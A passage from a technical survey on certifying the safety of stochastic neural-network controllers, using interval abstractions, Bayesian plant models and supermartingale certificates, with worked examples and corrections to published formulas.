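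The printed formula for this step is wrong because it uses one minus the other actions' lowest scores instead of the scores themselves. With two actions, a highest score of 0 and a lowest competing score of −2 should give an upper probability of 0.88, but the formula gives 0.05. An upper bound that is too low would invalidate the guarantee, so a reimplementation needs the corrected formula.

The plant is deterministic, so each action leads from a cell to one set of next states, and the interval for the action's probability becomes the interval for the transition's probability. If an action's probability varies too much within a cell, the program splits the cell. It samples 1,000 states, looks for the cut that best separates high probabilities from low ones, and repeats until the spread in probability is below a chosen limit. To save time, it can also merge a new set of states into an earlier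 one that contains it.

Bacci and Parker tested policies for three tasks: hitting a ball so that it keeps bouncing, following a car without overtaking it, and balancing a pendulum. The table shows some of their results.

| Task and number of steps | Cell shape | Spread limit | Merging | Failure bound | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, small starting region, 20 | Rectangles | 0.1 | Yes | 0 | 1 |
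| Bouncing ball, large starting region, 20 | Rectangles | 0.1 | Yes | 0.63 | 30 |
| Bouncing ball, large starting region, 20 | Rectangles | 0.1 | No | 0.006 | 91 |
| Bouncing ball, large starting region, 20 | Octagons | 0.1 | Yes | 0 | 33 |
| Cruise control, 7 | Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 0.62 | 29 |
| Cruise control, 7 | Rectangles | 0.33 | Yes | 0.084 | 85 |
| Cruise control, 7 | Rectangles | 0.33 | No | 0.040 | 176 |
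| Cruise control, 7 | Octagons | 0.33 | No | 0.031 | 152 |
| Pendulum, 6 | Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 0.057 | 71 |

For cruise control, tightening the spread limit from 0.5 to 0.33 lowered the bound from 0.62 to 0.084, but the computation took almost three times as long. Using octagonal cells, the analysis proved that the ball never stops bouncing within 20 steps. With rectangular cells, it took longer and could not rule out a small probability of failure. More general polygons didn't help with cruise control. For the pendulum, runs with smaller spread limits or other cell shapes exceeded the three-hour time limit.

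These short horizons were typically the longest the program could handle in three hours. Bacci and Parker also give no simulated failure rates, so it isn't clear how much of the pendulum's 0.057 is real risk.

The proof that the bound is valid has a gap. It lets the opponent give every action its upper probability at once, although these probabilities usually add up to more than one. The proof works if the opponent instead uses the true action probabilities, which are always allowed.

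### Random weights in the plant model

Wicker and colleagues apply the recursion to their noisy BNN plant model, with a deterministic policy. They compute a lower bound on the reach-avoid probability, starting with 1 for cells in the goal. In the simplest version, each backward step does the following for every other cell:

1. Choose a target value v, based on the bounds already computed for nearby cells.
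2. Draw a weight vector from the posterior and widen it into a box by adding a margin to each weight.
3. Compute a region that contains every next state, for all states in the cell, all weights in the box and all noise values within a fixed limit.
4. Keep the box if every cell this region touches has a bound of at least v.
5. After repeating this for many draws, multiply v by the total posterior probability of the boxes kept and by the coverage of the noise limit.

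Overlapping boxes must be trimmed so that no weights are counted twice. If the posterior is a collection of sampled weight vectors, as with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, each vector has its own probability and needs no box. A Gaussian posterior needs wide boxes. The plant model for the navigation tasks has 554 weights and biases, and if these were independent, a box extending three standard deviations either side of each mean would contain only 22 percent of the probability.

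The noise limit creates a more basic restriction. With n state variables and coverage η for the noise in each, all n noise values are within the limit with probability ηⁿ. The method counts everything outside it as failure, as in the general coverage argument. A cell's new bound is therefore at most ηⁿ times the highest bound from the previous backward step. If a state needs at least j steps to reach the goal, its bound can't exceed

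(ηⁿ)ʲ.

Wicker and colleagues use η = 0.99, and their point mass has four state variables. Each step then multiplies the bound by at most 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.961, so a state that needs ten steps can't have a certified probability above 0.961¹⁰ ≈ 0.67. This limit holds no matter how safe the system is or how small the cells are.

Choosing η = 0.9999 would raise the ten-step limit to 0.996, but the noise limit would grow from 2.6 to 3.9 standard deviations. This would enlarge the region of possible next states, making it more likely to touch a cell with a low bound. Leaving the noise untruncated would also avoid the problem. For fixed weights, the probability of landing in a box-shaped cell is easy to calculate, so the noise could enter the recursion through intervals instead.

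In the hardest of the three navigation tasks, the agent has to weave between five triangular obstacles. The original policy had an average lower bound of 0.189, and only 19 percent of states had a bound above zero. After Wicker and colleagues chose new actions to maximise the bound, these figures rose to 0.710 and 91 percent. Certifying 50 steps took about six hours on 90 processor cores.

Some of the published averages are hard to reconcile with the limit from truncation. In the easiest task, the bound averages 0.789 over all states after the new actions, and 80.8 percent of states have a bound above zero, so those states must average about 0.976. But truncation limits the bound to 0.961 outside the goal, so about 40 percent of the states with a bound above zero would have to be in the goal.

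Deeper plant models gave looser bounds. The average bound was 0.811 with one hidden layer, 0.763 with two and 0.621 with three. Drawing more weight samples raised the three-layer average to 0.867 but took one and a half times as long. Much of the loss at three layers therefore came from the sampling settings rather than the system.

*Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021), which presents an earlier version of the method, compares its bounds with simulation for states close to the goal. For a point mass with a learned policy, 73.8 percent of simulated runs succeeded and the average bound was 0.444. After the policy was trained to raise the bound, 98.6 percent of runs succeeded and the average bound was 0.960. A hovercraft succeeded in every simulated run before and after this training, but its bound rose from 0.668 to 0.971,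 so its first policy was apparently about as safe as its second but harder to certify.

### Multiplying the intervals

None of these four methods covers both a policy that samples its actions and a plant with noise. Bacci and Parker note that their model could easily include other discrete sources of randomness. Doing so means multiplying their action intervals by intervals for the plant.

Suppose that from every state in a cell, the policy chooses action uᵢ with a probability between lᵢ and hᵢ. After that action, the plant moves to cell q′ with a probability between pᵢ and rᵢ. The closed-loop kernel sums the products of these probabilities, so for every state x in the cell,

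Σᵢ lᵢ pᵢ ≤ Q(q′ | x) ≤ Σᵢ hᵢ rᵢ.

Take a cell with two actions:

| Action | Probability of choosing it | Probability of failure after it |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| Second | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 |

Multiplying the upper limits gives a failure bound of 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.078. But 0.9 and 0.2 add up to 1.1, so no policy can have those probabilities. If the action probabilities have to sum to one, the worst case is 0.2 for the riskier second action and 0.8 for the first, which gives a bound of 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.076.

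A method that uses only the set of possible actions has to assume the worst one, which gives a bound of 0.3. Applying the approach of Katz and colleagues to a softmax policy would give the same result, because softmax gives every action a positive probability. If every cell were like this one, the ten-step failure bounds would be 0.56 with simple multiplication, 0.55 with probabilities constrained to sum to one, and 0.97 with the worst action.

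The sum-to-one condition matters more when the intervals are wide. If each of four actions could have any probability from 0 to 1, simple multiplication treats each action separately, and the four worst cases can add up to a "probability" above one.

To apply the condition in the recursion, the opponent makes two choices at each step. For each action, the opponent first picks the worst plant probabilities that lie within their intervals and sum to one. The opponent then picks the worst action probabilities in the same way:

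F_k(q) = max over action probabilities c of Σᵢ cᵢ · [ max over plant probabilities tᵢ of Σ tᵢ(q′) F_{k−1}(q′) ].

The same fill-the-worst-first rule as before can compute both maxima. Keeping the two stages separate also avoids the looser bound that comes from merging them into one interval for each pair of cells.

Stacking the noises into one disturbance gives the same answer for this cell. Suppose the policy picks its action using a uniform random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.8, the policy picks the first action from every state in the cell. If it is above 0.9, the policy picks the second action from every state. Between 0.8 and 0.9, the action depends on the state, so the opponent chooses it. The failure bound is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.076.

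We can divide the range of a continuous action, such as a steering angle, into pieces and treat each piece as one action. The probability interval for a piece comes from the range of means and standard deviations that the network computes within the cell. The plant interval must cover every state in the cell and every action in the piece. If both noises are normal and add together, as in the lane example, it is better to combine them first and divide only their sum.

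The same scheme works for a BNN controller that redraws its weights at each step. If there are finitely many weight vectors, one can compute the action intervals for each network and average them by the probability of each vector to get valid intervals for the averaged policy. If the weights stay fixed for a whole run, one must either add them to the state or do a separate calculation for each draw.

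If the plant has finitely many states, the cells and intervals are unnecessary. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) combines the policy with an MDP to form an ordinary Markov chain, which a model checker can analyse.

### Splitting cells and the cost of dimension

Even when the action probabilities sum to one, the bound of 0.076 may be far too high, because each interval can take its worst value at a different state. A well-trained policy tends to avoid an action where that action is dangerous. Suppose the failure probability rises steadily from the left end of the cell to the right, from 0.01 to 0.02 for the first action and from 0.1 to 0.3 for the second. Over the same distance, the probability of choosing the second action falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

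The true failure probability is then 0.028 at the left end and 0.048 at the right, and it never exceeds 0.048 in between. The bound of 0.076 combines the left end's action probabilities with the right end's failure probabilities, although no single state has both.

Splitting the cell in half limits how far apart these states can be. In the right half, the second action has a probability of at most 0.15, so the bound is 0.85 × 0.02 + 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.062. The left half has a bound of 0.052. With four equal cells, the highest bound is 0.055. Each time the cell width halves, the highest bound's excess over the true maximum of 0.048 also halves, from 0.028 to 0.014 to 0.007.

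Halving the cell width multiplies the number of cells by 2ⁿ for n state variables, or by 16 for the four-variable point mass. With m cells along each of n dimensions, Wicker and colleagues' method requires on the order of N · mⁿ cell evaluations for N steps. At 100 cells per dimension, the partition has 10,000 cells for two variables, 100 million for four and 10²⁴ for twelve. Choosing the best action as well multiplies the work by tᶜ if the action has c components with t values each.

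Katz and colleagues split cells only where needed, which can greatly reduce computation when large regions have the same action or a low risk. In the worst case, the number of cells still grows exponentially with the dimension of the state space. They consider their method unsuitable for controllers that take images as input.

Wicker and colleagues obtained a bound of about 0.5 for a 48-dimensional version of their task, but only for a single step towards a nearby goal. The program then needs only the cells around the current state, whereas a run of many steps would need bounds for every cell it might pass through.

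Storing the probabilities for each state variable separately also saves memory. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) does this for intervals estimated from data. In tests that included a pendulum, a unicycle and a four-dimensional robot model, the method used up to 23 times less memory than an ordinary interval MDP and gave lower bounds on the probability of success that were up to 25 percentage points higher.

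The method assumes that the next values of the state variables are independent given the current state and action. Averaging over a random policy's actions too early can break this assumption. In the earlier example, a random acceleration makes the next position and speed correlated, but they can be independent once the acceleration is fixed. This is another reason to keep the action and the plant as separate stages in the recursion.

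## Certificates that must decrease on average over all the noise

The backward recursion computes a new value for every cell at every step, so the amount of computation grows with the horizon. A supermartingale certificate replaces all these values with a single function of the state. If that function satisfies a condition involving only one step of the system, it gives a lower bound on the reach-avoid probability with no time limit.

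A supermartingale is a random sequence whose expected next value, given everything so far, is never above its present value. An example is the money a gambler has after each game, if the gambler can't borrow and only plays games that favour the casino. The probability that the gambler ever holds ten times the starting sum is at most 1/10.

### The conditions and the proof

The certificate of Žikelić and colleagues, the reach-avoid supermartingale, is a continuous function V of the state. For a chosen p below 1, it must satisfy four conditions:

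- V(x) ≥ 0 at every state;
- V(x) ≤ 1 at every starting state;
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state;
- for some fixed ε > 0, E[ V(x′) | x ] ≤ V(x) − ε at every state outside the goal where V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p).

For p = 0.99, V must rise from at most 1 to at least 100 before the system can become unsafe, although it decreases on average at every step. The safety certificates that Mallik and Žikelić extended to unknown parameters have the same form, but without a goal and with ε = 0.

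*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof. Let σ be the first step at which the system is in the goal or V is at least 1/(1 − p).

1. Before σ, V falls by at least ε per step on average, but it can't fall below zero. The total average fall, ε · E[σ], is therefore at most the starting value, which is at most 1. So E[σ] ≤ 1/ε, and σ is finite with probability 1.
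2. Since V never rises on average before σ, its average value at σ is at most its starting value, and so at most 1.
3. By Markov's inequality, V is at least 1/(1 − p) at σ with probability at most 1 − p.
4. With probability at least p, V is therefore below 1/(1 − p) at σ, which means that the system is in the goal. V was also below this level at every earlier step, so the system has not visited an unsafe state.

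The first step also gives a bound for a finite horizon. A run is still undecided after N steps with probability at most 1/(ε(N + 1)), so the system succeeds within N steps with probability at least p − 1/(ε(N + 1)).

### Three certificates for one vehicle

Suppose a vehicle on a wide road follows x′ = 0.5x + a + w. As in the lane example, the noises are independent and normal, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4. The vehicle starts within 1.5 of the middle and has to get within 1 of it. It fails if it first gets 3 or more away from the middle.

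The function V(x) = x²/2.25 is at most 1 at every start and at least 4 at every unsafe state. Setting 1/(1 − p) = 4 gives p = 0.75. To check the last condition, we need the average of x′²:

E[ x′² ] = 0.25x² + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25x² + 0.25.

V therefore falls by (0.75x² − 0.25)/2.25 on average, which is at least 0.22 everywhere outside the goal. This proves that the vehicle succeeds with probability at least 0.75. Steeper functions prove more:

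| Certificate V(x) | Value at the unsafe edge | Smallest average fall | Proved success probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| x²/2.25 | 4 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| (x/1.5)⁴ | 16 | 0.07 | 0.937 |
| cosh(3.5x)/cosh(5.25) | 190 | 0.03 | 0.994 |

The true failure probability is below one in 100,000, so even the best of these bounds is conservative. A useful bound over unlimited time is possible here even with unbounded noise, because a run ends when it reaches the goal.

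Certificates can also be combined. The steepest one gives the best safety bound but a poor time bound. The quadratic one shows that a run lasts at most 4.5 steps on average, so the probability that it is still undecided after 100 steps is at most 0.045. Together they prove that a run succeeds within 100 steps with probability at least 0.95.

*Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification* (Xue, 2024) proves that, for safety over unlimited time, a certificate exists for every true bound. The failure probability, as a function of the starting state, is itself a certificate and gives an exact bound. Any gap between a certified bound and the true probability therefore comes from the choice of function or the way the conditions are checked. Xue proves similar results for reach-avoid under extra assumptions, such as that every run almost surely reaches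 the goal or leaves the safe set.

### What still holds for a sampled policy

The theorem assumes a deterministic policy, but it can also cover a sampled one if we stack the action noise and redrawn weights into the disturbance z. The last condition then becomes

E_z[ V(F(x, z)) ] ≤ V(x) − ε.

The proof is unchanged as long as V decreases on average at every step, whatever happened before. This holds if the controller draws a new z at each step. If the controller keeps the same sampled weights for the whole run, V must also depend on those weights.

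In the example, suppose the controller redraws its gain at each step from a distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. This adds 0.01x² to the average of x′², but V still falls by at least 0.21 on average, so the bound of 0.75 still holds.

The quadratic certificate still holds if a and w depend on each other in an unknown way within a step. The variance of a + w is then at most 0.7² = 0.49, and V falls by at least 0.11 on average. This certificate uses only means and variances, so the noises don't have to be normal either. The other two certificates require more information about the distributions, and the quartic one fails if the noises are perfectly correlated.

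The theorem's remaining assumptions matter mainly for checking the conditions by computer. A program can't test every state, so Žikelić and colleagues test the points of a grid and demand a larger fall:

E[ V(x′) ] < V(x) − τK,  where  K = L_V · (L_f · (L_π + 1) + 1).

Here τ is the largest distance from any state to its grid point, and L_V, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the plant and the policy. Between a grid point and a nearby state, the action changes by at most L_π · τ and the next state by at most L_f · (L_π + 1) · τ. The average of V(x′) therefore changes by at most L_V · L_f · (L_π + 1) · τ. The extra 1 in K accounts for the change in V(x) itself.

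For a normal policy with a one-dimensional action μ(x) + σ(x)ξ, the action's Lipschitz constant is at most L_μ + |ξ| · L_σ. The test averages over ξ, and the mean of |ξ| is about 0.8, so we can replace L_π with L_μ + 0.8L_σ instead of truncating the noise.

If the policy picks from a few discrete actions, the program can average over them directly by summing π(u | x) · E_w[ V(f(x, u, w)) ] over u. This sum varies smoothly if the action probabilities do, but the margin must then also cover changes in those probabilities.

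The grid also needs a bounded state space. Xue calls this a strong assumption, because the system must never leave the space under any disturbance, and many systems have no such bounded set. For the vehicle on the wide road, we can stop the state at ±4, as we did at ±2 in the lane example.

### Averaging a neural certificate

When V is a neural network, its average over the noise has no known formula. Badings and colleagues bound it from above by dividing the noise space into cells C:

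E[ V(F(x, z)) ] ≤ Σ Pr[ z ∈ C ] · max over z in C of V(F(x, z)).

The program bounds each maximum by passing a range of inputs through the network, layer by layer. If the noises are independent, a cell's probability is the product of the probabilities for its sides.

Žikelić and colleagues describe the same method, but the formula in their appendix uses the volume of the largest cell instead of each cell's probability. With equal cells, this is correct for noise that is uniform on a unit cube. For noise that is uniform between 0 and 0.1, the cell volumes add up to only 0.1, so the supposed upper bound can be about a tenth of the true average. An implementation should use the cell probabilities.

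In the vehicle example, x² is 1 at the grid point x = 1, and the true average of x′² from there is 0.50. Sixteen cells, each half a standard deviation wide, and two tail cells cover the combined noise a + w. In the tails, x′² can be as large as 16, but their total probability is below 0.0001. The 18 cells give an upper bound of 0.67 on that average, which leaves room below 1 for the margin.

Dividing a and w separately in the same way takes 18² = 324 cells and gives a worse bound, about 0.74. Within each cell, both noises can take their worst values at once, so the next state can vary more.

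The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of noise dimensions. With 10 cells per dimension, three dimensions need 1,000 cells and six need 1,000,000. The program repeats the sum at every grid point, so a grid of a million states would need a billion evaluations with three noise dimensions and a trillion with six. A controller with 17 random weights would need 10¹⁷ cells for the weights alone.

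### Reducing the number of cells

Noises that add together can be merged before the division into cells, as in the 18-cell calculation. Merging can also remove most of the extra computation that random weights require. If only the output layer is random, its weights are independent and normal, and the action is one-dimensional, then the action in a given state is a weighted sum of normal variables, so it is normal too. Its mean and variance follow from the activations of the last hidden layer, and one noise dimension replaces all 17 weights. With random weights in earlier layers, the action generally doesn't have such a simple distribution.

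If the certificate, the plant and the policy's mean action are polynomials, the average of V(x′) can be computed without cells. It is a polynomial in x whose coefficients depend on moments of the noise, such as E[a²] and E[w⁴]. If the noises are independent, a mixed moment such as E[a²w²] equals E[a²]E[w²]. A polynomial of degree four in six noise variables has at most 210 terms, compared with a million cells. This method doesn't apply to clipped actions or ReLU networks, which are not polynomials.

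One can also average over some of the noise and take the worst case over the rest. Suppose x = 1 and the action noise can take any value from −0.9 to 0.9. If the action noise is fixed before the plant noise is drawn, the largest average of x′² is (0.5 + 0.9)² + 0.16 = 2.12. This is above the current value of x², which is 1, so the quadratic certificate fails.

The approach works much better for a small source of noise. If the action noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the plant noise 0.497, a limit of ±0.15 on the action noise gives 0.65² + 0.247 = 0.67. The test needs an upper bound on the average, so it must also include values beyond the limit. They have probability 0.0027 and can make x′² as large as 16, which raises the total to 0.71. This calculation assumes a and w are independent.

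### Experiments with deterministic policies

In 2022, Žikelić and colleagues trained the policy and the certificate together, both as neural networks. Training alternated with checking, as in Lechner and colleagues' search for safe weights, and the certificate network trained on any violations found. They tested the method on three tasks with two state variables and bounded noise.

A comparison method trained certificates only to prove that the system reaches the goal, then rescaled them to obtain a reach-avoid bound. It gave bounds of 0.834 for a linear system with clipped actions and 0.479 for a pendulum, but no result for collision avoidance. The full method gave 0.933, 0.921 and 0.904, respectively.

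Certifying an already trained policy was harder. The method failed on all three tasks when the policies were trained only briefly and then kept fixed. When it could also adjust the policy, it certified reach-avoid probabilities of 0.967 for the linear system and 0.809 for collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum.

All the certified policies were deterministic. Training added Gaussian noise to the actions only in its first phase, while shrinking the noise's standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.05. A policy that kept the remaining noise after deployment would need a new certificate that averages over it.

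High probabilities are hard to certify with this method because V has to rise from at most 1 on the starting states to at least 1/(1 − p) on the unsafe ones. For p = 0.999999, V has to reach a million, so L_V is huge and the grid has to be extremely fine. Badings and colleagues therefore train the network to represent the logarithm of V, which only has to reach about 13.8. In the vehicle example, the steepest certificate has a slope of about 667 at the unsafe edge, while the slope of its logarithm never exceeds 3.5.

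The grid margin now multiplies the certificate by a factor instead of adding a fixed amount. In one example, with p = 0.9999, this allows a grid more than 60 times coarser in each dimension. The method also computes tighter Lipschitz constants by giving different weights to a network's neurons and using the shape of the ReLU function. For a small example network, this lowers the constant from 10 to 4. The method refines the grid only where a test fails and a finer grid could help.

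The comparison used a reimplementation of the older method and gave both methods 30 minutes per run. A probability level counted as certified if at least eight of ten runs finished.

| Task | Highest level certified by the older method | Average time of the new method for 0.999999 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 0.999 | 42 s |
| Pendulum | 0.8 | 137 s |
| Collision avoidance | 0.8 | 137 s |

More state variables made the problem harder. The method certified a probability bound of 0.999999 on one task with three variables, but only 0.9999 for a robot moving in a plane. With four variables, it certified 0.9999 within 90 minutes in just five of ten runs.

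These policies were deterministic as well. Badings and colleagues trained the initial policies with several reinforcement learning algorithms, but their method certifies a function that gives one action per state, and it may change that function along the way. Adding one dimension of action noise, divided into 10 cells, would make each average take ten times as long to compute. If the averages took up all the computing time, a 137-second run would take about 23 minutes.

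### Value functions and more general tasks

Reinforcement learning already computes something similar to a certificate, the value function. A policy's value function gives the expected total of future rewards from each state, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ below 1. Abate, Contro and colleagues show in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) that, with suitable rewards, 1/(1 − γ) minus the value function is a valid certificate.

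Their certificates cover tasks such as "whenever the robot keeps visiting the loading area, it also keeps visiting the charger". The reward is 1 while the robot is at the charger or in a region from which it will never visit either place again. On the way to a reward, the remaining delay shrinks on average, so the value rises and the certificate falls. If the expected time from the loading area to a reward is at most H steps, the certificate falls there by at least (1 − γ)γ^(H−1) per step, which is about 0.0037 for γ = 0.99 and H = 100.

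Abate and colleagues define the policy as a stochastic kernel, so their theory covers policies that sample their actions, and the value function already averages over both the actions and the plant noise. However, the certificates apply only to tasks that the system completes with probability 1. The experiments used a grid world with finitely many states, where every average is a finite sum, so they didn't test how much computation it takes to average over continuous noise.

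*Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) allows any required probability for the same broad class of tasks. In one example, a random walk starts between 2 and 3, moves by a uniform random amount between −2 and 1 at each step, and stops forever if it passes 100. The task is to keep returning to zero or below. The walk drifts downwards but has a tiny chance of passing 100 first, so no certificate for probability 1 can exist. The algorithms require the plant and the controller to be described by polynomial inequalities, and the controller is a deterministic function of the state and its own memory.
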